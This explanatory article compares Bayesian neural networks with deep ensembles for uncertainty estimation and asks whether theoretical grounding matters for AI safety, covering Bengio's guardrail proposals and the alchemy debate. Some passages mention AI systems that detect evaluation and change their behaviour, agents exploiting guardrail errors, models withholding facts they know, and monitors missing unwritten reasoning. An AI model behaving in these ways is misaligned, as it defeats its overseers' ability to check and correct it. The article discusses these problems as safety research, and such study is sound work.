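# Does theoretical grounding matter for safety when cheap heuristics perform as well?

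## Deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and formal justification

Machine learning often offers a choice between a principled method and a heuristic for the same job. A principled method is derived from a stated ideal or theorem. Examples include Bayesian inference and differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on what a system's output can reveal about any one person in its data. A heuristic is a method that people adopted because it works in tests, without a derivation to explain why or when it works. Heuristics usually need fewer resources and often score about as well on standard tests. Researchers disagree about the value of formal justification, meaning a mathematical result of the form "if these assumptions hold, the method has this property". They disagree most about its value for data unlike the data a system learned from.

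The best-known case concerns uncertainty estimates, which indicate how far a user should rely on a neural network's answer. A Bayesian neural network derives these estimates from probability theory, while a deep ensemble produces them by training the same network several times and averaging the results. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles, called them "non-Bayesian", and reported uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of approximate Bayesian networks.

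### Probabilities and how to score them

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and scores each possible label. Its last layer computes a raw number for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. This calculation does not ensure that the numbers match how often each label is correct. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) describes them as uncalibrated confidence scores that people often read as probabilities.

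A classifier is calibrated when its confidence, the probability it gives to the label it picks, matches how often it is right. If its confidence is close to 0.9 on each of 100 images and it is right on 80 of them, it is overconfident by about 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of this gap across bins of predictions with similar confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the result depends on the width of the bins. A classifier can also be calibrated without being accurate. On a test set of half cats and half dogs, a classifier that gives each label a probability of 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell cats from dogs.

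Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that miscalibration had grown even as classification error fell, and that a very simple fix, temperature scaling, often worked best. It divides every logit by one number, which the developer chooses on held-out data. With two labels and a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Guo and colleagues recommended the fix without knowing why newer networks had become overconfident. Their diagnosis also no longer fits all newer networks, since *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) cites research in which later designs, such as vision transformers, were markedly better calibrated.

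Benchmarks mostly use scores that reward both calibration and accuracy. The log predictive density is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer, or of the probability density if the answer is continuous, such as a price. Tables usually report its negative, the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between each label's probability and the truth (1 for the correct label, 0 for the rest), averaged over the labels. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 and the animal is a cat, the negative log-likelihood is 0.105 and the Brier score is 0.01. If the animal is a dog, they are 2.303 and 0.81. The negative log-likelihood has no upper limit and is infinite when the model gives the true label a probability of zero.

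Both are proper scoring rules, which means that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. If 70 per cent of a set of blurry photographs show cats, predicting a probability of 0.7 for each gives an average negative log-likelihood of 0.61, while predicting 0.9 gives 0.76, which is worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training classifiers, is already a proper scoring rule.

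### Two kinds of uncertainty, and distribution shift

A classifier may give "cat" a probability of 0.5 for different reasons. The photograph may be so dark that nobody could identify the animal. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Or the animal may be of a breed that the training data hardly covered. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

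Klein uses a test that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The data follow a gently rising sine curve. Some stretches have dense training points and little noise (a standard deviation of 0.05), while others have half as many points and noise five times as large. The gaps between these stretches have no data. A good method should assign high aleatoric uncertainty to the noisy stretches and high epistemic uncertainty to the gaps.

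The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helps decide what to do next. More data will not help if the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026), whereas high epistemic uncertainty suggests that better data or models could. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that richer data can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, though more of the same data cannot. An infrared camera, for example, might resolve the ambiguity in the dark photograph. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen model and inputs.

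Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs may be given pictures taken at night, but the correct label for a cat is the same. If a hospital changes its definition of a disease, that relation does change, and the same scan may call for a different label. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, good calibration on ordinary test data is a weak guide to calibration under shift, and temperature scaling does not eliminate the difference.

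### Bayes' rule for network weights

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over all settings. It starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which states how plausible each weight setting $w$ is before any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

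The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. The result, $p(w \mid D)$, is the posterior. The most probable weight setting under the posterior is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights approximates this solution, because the penalty acts as a prior that favours small weights.

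To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the Bayesian method averages over every weight setting, with the posterior as the weighting:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

The Bayesian model average combines the predictions of all possible weight settings in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Suppose only two settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the first gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. The average would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The MAP solution uses only the more probable setting, so it would give 0.9. With more data the posterior narrows, the settings that remain probable agree in their predictions, and epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

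For a real network nobody can compute the integral. The output depends on the weights in too tangled a way for a formula, and brute force fails at once: trying ten values for each of only 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations. The posterior of a large network also has many regions of high probability, so a careful look around one good setting can miss most of them. What remains is approximation, usually by drawing a limited number of weight settings and averaging their predictions. The main methods are these:

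- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose low ground is high posterior probability, and the places it visits become exact samples from the posterior if the run goes on for ever.
- Variational inference takes a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it until it lies as close as possible to the posterior.
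- The Laplace approximation fits one Gaussian around the MAP solution and sets its width from the curvature of the loss there.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random share of the network's units on each of several passes, a trick that developers otherwise use only in training, and reads uncertainty from the spread of the predictions.
- SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through in its last phase.

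HMC comes closest to the posterior but needs an extraordinary amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips for a small image classifier and about 41,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step needed a pass through all the training data, so three chains of 290 samples took more than 60 million passes, or epochs. They presented this as a research tool and did not recommend deploying it. Even then, the chains had not fully converged. By a standard diagnostic, about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities agreed well across the chains, but some individual weights clearly did not.

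Variational inference, the Laplace approximation, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG take less compute but approximate the posterior less closely, since they all tend to stay near a single peak. They also need tuning that the theory does not specify. Klein reports that, in practice, developers using variational training have to shrink the term that ties the weights to the prior, because at full strength it can lead the network to predict nothing but uncertainty. They are then no longer optimising the objective that was derived, so a working Bayesian neural network is itself partly heuristic.

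### The deep ensemble recipe

The algorithm of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues leaves the posterior aside.

1. Take a network that outputs a probability distribution, and choose a proper scoring rule as its training loss. For a classifier, ordinary cross-entropy will do. For a numerical prediction, the network outputs a mean and a variance.
2. Choose the number of members, $M$. The recommended default is 5.
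3. Give each member its own random starting weights.
4. Train each member separately on the whole training set, shuffled in its own random order.
5. Optionally, add to each training example a copy that shifts every input value slightly (by 1 per cent of its range) in the direction that raises the loss, and train on both. This is adversarial training, and its purpose here is to smooth the predictions.
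6. To predict, run all the members and average their probabilities with equal weight.

Builders of ensembles have often trained each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead gave every member all the data, and found that resampling produced worse results. Random initial weights and random data order were enough to make the members differ. The adversarial step helped on some datasets and mattered less as the ensemble grew. Jain and Bates define the method without it.

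Training, storing and running an ensemble of $M$ networks takes $M$ times the computation and storage of a single network, though the members can train in parallel. The gains shrink quickly as members are added. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2 per cent for one network, 19.1 for five and 18.7 for ten. Negative log-likelihood fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then to 0.789.

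A five-member deep ensemble takes far less computing than HMC but more than Monte Carlo dropout or variational inference. The longest training runs in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) took 1,200 epochs, so five such members would need 6,000, about a ten-thousandth of the HMC figure. The networks differ, so only the order of magnitude means much. Monte Carlo dropout needs just one training run, and Gillis and Trappenberg put variational inference at roughly two, compared with five for the ensemble. The ensemble does save engineering work, because it uses standard training code and needs little tuning.

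### A worked example: the same average, different disagreement

Suppose the three members of an ensemble give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being a cat, while the three members of another ensemble all give 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both ensembles, so it does not reflect the strong disagreement among the members of the first.

The usual way to measure the difference uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and for two labels it peaks at 0.693 when each has half. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Write $p_m$ for member $m$'s prediction and $\bar p$ for the average. Then

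$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

A prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a prediction of 0.5 has 0.693.

| Members' probabilities of "cat" | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
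| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

About 0.25 nats of the first ensemble's uncertainty come from disagreement between its members, which suggests that more training data of this kind might resolve it. The second ensemble gives no such indication.

The formula comes from Bayesian inference. When the members are samples from the posterior, the last term estimates the mutual information between label and weights, which is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. But the calculation needs only a list of predictions, as Christensen and colleagues point out. Applying it to a deep ensemble uses the formula without the premise that the members are posterior samples.

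*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the objection that mutual information need not be highest under complete ignorance, and favors splitting variance instead of entropy. In the example, the epistemic part of the variance is 0.107 out of a total of 0.25 for the first ensemble and zero for the second, so both measures are positive only for the first.

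Christensen and colleagues found a different problem, which arises when an ensemble has few members and they are very confident. Suppose four of five members give "cat" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9. The aleatoric part is 0.065 nats and the epistemic part only 0.033, although all the uncertainty comes from one member that differs from the rest. They proved that, for two labels, no other arrangement with the same total uncertainty gives a smaller aleatoric part; for more labels this is a conjecture that their simulations support. In their experiments, the epistemic share fell to about 20 per cent for the largest networks and rose when they added members. The epistemic part therefore depends partly on the number of members, $M$, which the developer's budget usually determines.

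### Three senses of justification

People who say a method "has a justification" may mean that it was derived from an ideal, that its outputs come with a guarantee, or that someone explained its success afterward.

Bayesian neural networks derive from an ideal in which probability theory determines both the posterior and the model average, given the prior and the likelihood. But the result depends heavily on those two choices. Developers often choose the prior for convenience, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned that such priors can produce unreasonable uncertainties. They added that even an exact Bayesian model average is not guaranteed to be robust when the data shift in ways the model does not allow for. The derivation also covers only the exact integral, which nobody computes.

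Conformal prediction is the clearest case in this field of a mathematical guarantee on a system's outputs. It uses a model's scores and a held-out calibration set to produce a set of labels that contains the true one with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. The model can be a deep ensemble or anything else, and the guarantee does not depend on why its scores are good. A pure heuristic can therefore have a guarantee that a Bayesian neural network lacks on its own, despite the network's theoretical grounding. The guarantee does require the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution, and the 90 per cent holds only on average over inputs.

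The theoretical explanations of deep ensembles came after the method itself. Researchers have connected deep ensembles to Bayesian inference in several ways. Nine years after the original proposal, Jain and Bates gave an account that does not treat the ensemble as Bayesian. They started from an estimator that retrains the model on randomly reweighted copies of the data, and proved that with enough data it matches the Bayesian mutual information. They then split the estimator into a part due to the choice of data and a part due to randomness in training. A deep ensemble captures the second part, which was larger in their experiments.

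That does improve our understanding, but it is weaker than a derivation. The theorem assumes that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly and that the data can identify it. Neural networks violate the second assumption, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The claim that training randomness dominates rests on measurements from particular tasks, and it could fail on a new task without contradicting any theorem.

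### Benchmark parity

Benchmark parity means that two methods score about equally on the same test data, so it is always relative to a dataset and a metric. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on ten regression problems. On predicting the output of a power plant, the two were at parity, with a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 2.79 for the ensemble and 2.80 for dropout. On a naval propulsion dataset, the ensemble clearly won, with −5.63 against −3.80. On a dataset about the energy use of buildings, the winner depended on the metric, as the ensemble had the better negative log-likelihood (1.38 against 1.99) but the worse average error (2.09 against 1.66).

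Methods with equal scores can also differ in ways that a user would care about. The log score and the Brier score depend only on the averaged prediction, so the two ensembles in the worked example, one with members at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the other with all members at 0.5, would score the same on that image whatever the animal turned out to be. Izmailov and colleagues also stress that strong benchmark results do not show that an algorithm approximates the true Bayesian model average.

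A developer of a medical or driving system wants assurance, which is justified confidence that the system will stay within stated limits in use. It will encounter inputs there that no test set sampled, and equal test performance alone doesn't show that a heuristic will handle those inputs as well as a theoretically grounded method.

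## The two sides of the dispute and where they part

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and fourteen co-authors proposed that developers of powerful AI should aim for quantitative guarantees and not rely on tests alone. In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so it depends heavily on how that model handles situations outside its training data. Bengio's research programme uses a Bayesian learner for this. In an online discussion of the proposal, Skalse defended that choice against Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thought the Bayesian part added little.

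### Patterns that fit the data equally well

Skalse started from how ordinary networks fail on unfamiliar inputs. An agent meant to collect coins learned to move to the right, and a network meant to detect criminality learned to detect smiles. In both cases, several patterns fitted the training data, and the network put far too much weight on the wrong one. He argued that a learner should keep track of all plausible alternatives, and that ensembles do not help much with this in practice.

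Bayes' rule shows what a Bayesian learner would do with the coins. Suppose the coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" then explain the training data $D$ equally well, and the likelihoods cancel:

$$\frac{p(\text{coin}\mid D)}{p(\text{right}\mid D)}=\frac{p(D\mid \text{coin})}{p(D\mid \text{right})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{coin})}{p(\text{right})}=\frac{p(\text{coin})}{p(\text{right})}$$

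If the prior gives both rules equal weight, the posterior does too, and the learner will be visibly uncertain on a level where the coin is to the left. If the prior favours "go right" by 99 to 1, the posterior does too, and the Bayesian learner is as confidently wrong as the ordinary network.

Greenblatt's objection concerned this dependence on the prior. Under the prior implicit in an ordinary network's design, he expected the posterior to be full of networks with the same spurious correlation as a trained ensemble. He also asked why someone with a better prior could not build it into ordinary training as a regulariser, a penalty that steers the weights. He is partly right, since any prior $p(w)$ with a computable density can serve as a training penalty of $-\log p(w)$. But training with that penalty approximates only the MAP solution, the single most probable set of weights, which lacks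 the spread of the posterior that would make the learner uncertain about the coin. Training several regularised networks may recover some of that spread.

Skalse granted that, with the same prior, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a large ensemble. He still saw four possible advantages in an explicitly Bayesian one:

1. A good approximation of the posterior might need an extremely large ensemble, while a Bayesian method might achieve it with far fewer resources.
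2. Researchers might find it easier to prove guarantees about a Bayesian learner.
3. Conditioning on very improbable events, such as the execution of a particular complex plan, might be easier.
4. The prior might be easier to interpret, or to reprogram.

He called these benefits speculative until there is a concrete algorithm to analyse. Greenblatt thought only the interpretable prior would be useful, and that an ensemble of interpretable predictors would provide most of the benefit without Bayesian methods.

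A small ensemble is likely to miss an improbable hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis with 1 per cent of the posterior probability predicts a disaster. An ensemble of five independent draws from the posterior will miss it about 95 per cent of the time ($0.99^5$). If the hypothesis has half the posterior probability, the ensemble will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. The full posterior is therefore worth computing mainly if a system should act on improbable hypotheses. Sceptics of Bengio's programme doubt that a system could act on them. A hypothesis such as "harm follows whenever humans would not understand what is going on" may never become improbable enough to ignore, and a system that stopped for every hypothesis of that kind would do nothing.

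Greenblatt was also more worried about models that represent a situation correctly but omit relevant facts from their outputs than about models that get the situation wrong. Alignment researchers call extracting this hidden information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Averaging over many models does not help if their outputs all omit the same fact. Skalse replied that a world model can be much narrower than the AI it is used to check. To show that a chess program cannot lose within a given number of moves, a verifier needs a model of the rules, which are far easier to learn than good play. Standard statistics can bound how often the learned rules are wrong. Greenblatt agreed that such checks help where people can already do them, but doubted that a world model could extend them very far without becoming about as capable as the AI itself.

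Papamarkou and colleagues made a broader case for Bayesian deep learning in a position paper published the same year. They argued that the field's focus on predictive accuracy neglects uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data, areas where Bayesian methods have more to offer.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out a version of the provable guarantees Skalse hopes for. It assumes access to a "Bayesian oracle" that can compute a posterior over theories of the world, and examines how a guardrail could use it to block dangerous actions. The paper illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it lets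 any theory, however far-fetched, block an action. The paper's solution is to listen to the most worried member among those whose theories remain plausible.

Write $\tau$ for a theory, $\tau^*$ for the true one, $x$ for a proposed action in its context and $H=1$ for harm. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once there are enough data,

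$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;P(H=1\mid x,\tilde\tau,D).$$

The proof relies on the true theory, $\tau^*$, having the highest posterior probability once there is enough data. The posterior of $\tilde\tau$ is then no higher than that of $\tau^*$, but its product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as high, so its predicted harm must also be at least as high. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

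An agent that chooses its own actions changes the data it sees, so its observations are not independent draws. For this case Bengio and colleagues ranked the theories by posterior probability and kept each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the surviving set $\mathcal I^\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every proposed action,

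$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal I^\alpha}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D).$$

This works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior probability never falls below $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, which is enough to keep it in the set.

Suppose four theories make these predictions about one action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
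|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The Bayesian model average puts the probability of harm at 0.054. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains theories A, B and C, and the bound is 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the set also includes D, and the bound rises to 0.90. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set no longer includes C, and the "bound" is 0.02, lower than the average. Whether a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would block the action therefore depends on $\alpha$.

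The condition on $\alpha$ is demanding because the true theory's prior probability may be tiny and unknown. If it were one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee would need $\alpha$ below one in a hundred million, which would mean including some very implausible theories. The theorem also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that the set of theories is countable and that the posterior is exact. Someone must also have specified what counts as harm, though the posterior can include some uncertainty about how to interpret that specification.

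Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a toy problem small enough for exact calculation. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action had a known list of ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list of the same kind determined which features earned a reward. If a reward exceeded a threshold, a device exploded and the episode ended, so seeking high rewards conflicted with staying safe. The agent started with equal belief in all 1,024 possible hidden lists. For comparison, one guardrail used the ordinary Bayesian average, and another was given the true probability of explosion, which the others did not have.

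Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At middling values, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the guarantee is vacuous for any $\alpha$ above about 0.001. In a separate run without a guardrail, danger estimates made with large values of $\alpha$ were usually too low for actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

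The extra theoretical grounding did not clearly improve the trade-off between reward and safety, even with an exact posterior and a list of theories that was certain to include the true one. It did provide a range of settings with a known maximum failure rate, but only by making the guardrail very cautious. The comparison is also little evidence about ensembles, since both guardrails had access to the exact posterior. A co-author who introduced the paper to other alignment researchers agreed that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. He described the aim as a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) that involves proofs, rather than a formal proof of safety.

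### Alchemy and the street light

The dispute is older than these proposals. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won an award for a ten-year-old paper, and in a talk for both of them at the machine learning conference NIPS in 2017, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises the charge as saying that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly. Alchemy can work, in that alchemists made useful discoveries. But Rahimi also pointed out, in remarks quoted in the news report *Google AI Expert*, that they believed in transmuting metals into gold and curing diseases with leeches. He thought that AI had become too important to society for such methods.

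In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they used "alchemy" to describe a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. By "rigor" they meant a quality of an investigation, which is a broader demand than a call for theorems. The remedies that Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed were largely experimental. According to *Google AI Expert*, these included removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results.

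Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that in the history of technology, the working device has almost always come before the theory. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance.

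LeCun's strongest example was neural networks, which had no guarantee that training would converge, although in practice it did. He wrote that researchers therefore abandoned them for more than ten years and worked on methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He also wanted better theory, and he told Rahimi to work on it instead of complaining.

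The episode is good evidence against discarding a method because it lacks a proof, but weaker evidence about whether such a method can be trusted to be safe. Researchers who wrongly neglected neural networks lost time, whereas a hospital that wrongly trusts a network's confidence may harm a patient. LeCun's examples also concern devices that people improved after watching them fail, so they are a poor guide to systems whose first serious failure would be too harmful to accept.

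Cryptography offers a better example for defenders of tested methods, because its schemes have to withstand deliberate attack. Many modern schemes have a security reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic and stored data, has no such proof. People trust it because cryptographers have had its full design since the late 1990s, have had strong incentives to break it, and have published what they found. AES is not a pure heuristic, since its designers proved limits on how well certain known attacks can work. It still shows that testing can justify a great deal of trust. But few machine learning methods have been tested for as long or as intensely, so the example doesn't show that a good benchmark score justifies that much trust.

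Windows on Theory draws the opposite lesson from cryptography, comparing the field before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. On this view, cryptography became reliable only once it had definitions of security. Both lessons can be right, because attackers, and therefore testers, can also use a precise definition of security to work out what would count as a break.

### The two sides in 2025 and 2026

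Bengio has since built an organisation around the theoretical approach. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its main project is the Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposed using such systems to monitor and restrain AI agents. His motive matches Skalse's complaint about ordinary networks. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he wrote that people cannot risk a superintelligent AI being confidently wrong about the harm an action could cause.

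Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The Bayesian posterior is still the target of training, but much of the safety argument now rests on how training works. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset that distinguishes facts from claims ("X is true" from "someone wrote X"), and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. A guardrail then withholds any answer for which the predicted increase in harm is too high.

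The theorem concerns Predictors that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail. At any step of training, the probability of having produced one satisfies

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues define $R_{\text{shell}}$ by grouping all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the share by at most 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

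Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare among random Predictors. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because nothing in training selects for such errors. The safety case depends on these arguments about plausible structure, since multiplying the two quantities is trivial. The theorem also measures safety relative to the posterior rather than the world, so it does not cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. It excludes honest mistakes, misuse by people and hostile inputs. The step that separates facts from claims is a list of requirements without a completed algorithm.

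The 2026 argument also includes a response to the ELK objection. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposed that the system express its hidden variables in natural language so that people can query them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have their own version of the dispute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Several popular interpretability methods similarly produce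 plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and to test it against explicit alternatives. Their evidence counts against untested heuristics, though a simple control experiment is enough to expose the problem.

Two leading laboratories have meanwhile moved towards methods whose results they can measure. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering of networks in favour of solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand fully the mechanisms of neural networks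 but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's team has chosen useful tools over a complete theory, partly because the need is urgent. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss more, and investigators need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems. Anthropic already has monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey reports that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

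### Four cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's position. Four of them separate the two sides.

If the members of a deep ensemble behave like samples from the posterior, the ensemble is a form of Bayesian inference that takes less compute, and some of the justification for Bayesian inference applies to it too. Greenblatt's objection would then be largely right, because the choice between the two methods would depend on compute. If the members differ from posterior samples, the methods' equal scores need another explanation, and the two could give different results on new data.

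**Does the principled method do better, or fail more predictably, when the data change?** A method could have worse average scores under distribution shift and still be safer if its users could tell in advance when it would fail. Supporters of theory expect the method's stated assumptions to give that warning. The coin example shows why they might not. The outcome depends on the prior, and few people can say what a prior over millions of weights implies about coins.

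The two sides disagree about whether guarantees matter against an adversary who adapts. An attacker looks for inputs that nobody thought to include in the test set. A proof that covers every input within some limit rules out successful attacks within that limit, but only if it applies to the system that people actually run. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem the possibility that an agent might learn to exploit errors in a neural network that only approximates the oracle. Supporters of heuristics can point to AES, which has no proof of security but has withstood years of attacks by cryptographers. That comparison supports a defence only if the defence has faced equally persistent attackers.

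**Can tests alone support a safety claim?** Bengio and colleagues point out in the oracle paper that nobody can test every combination of query and output, and that finding no bad behaviour in an evaluation doesn't guarantee there is none. Some AI systems can also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. But a theorem holds only if its assumptions do, and someone has to check those as well. Supporters of theory need assumptions that are easier to verify than the behaviour itself. A model of the rules of chess meets that standard, but nobody yet knows how to measure the share of dangerous Predictors among those whose loss falls within a given range.

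## Whether deep ensembles are a form of Bayesian inference

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian method, but later researchers have tried to derive them from Bayesian inference. These researchers disagree, mostly because they make different assumptions about the prior and about which solutions training reaches.

### Several basins or one

Gradient descent moves a network's weights downhill on a surface whose height is the training loss. The starting points that lead to the same low point form that point's basin of attraction. When the loss includes a penalty that represents the prior, low points are peaks of the posterior. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation usually place one Gaussian in one basin. The members of a deep ensemble start from different random points and tend to end in different basins.

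Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that an ensemble of networks from different basins approximates the Bayesian model average better than networks from a single basin do. Networks from one basin tend to make nearly the same predictions, so adding more of them barely changes the average. Networks from different basins can fit the training data equally well and still disagree about a new input.

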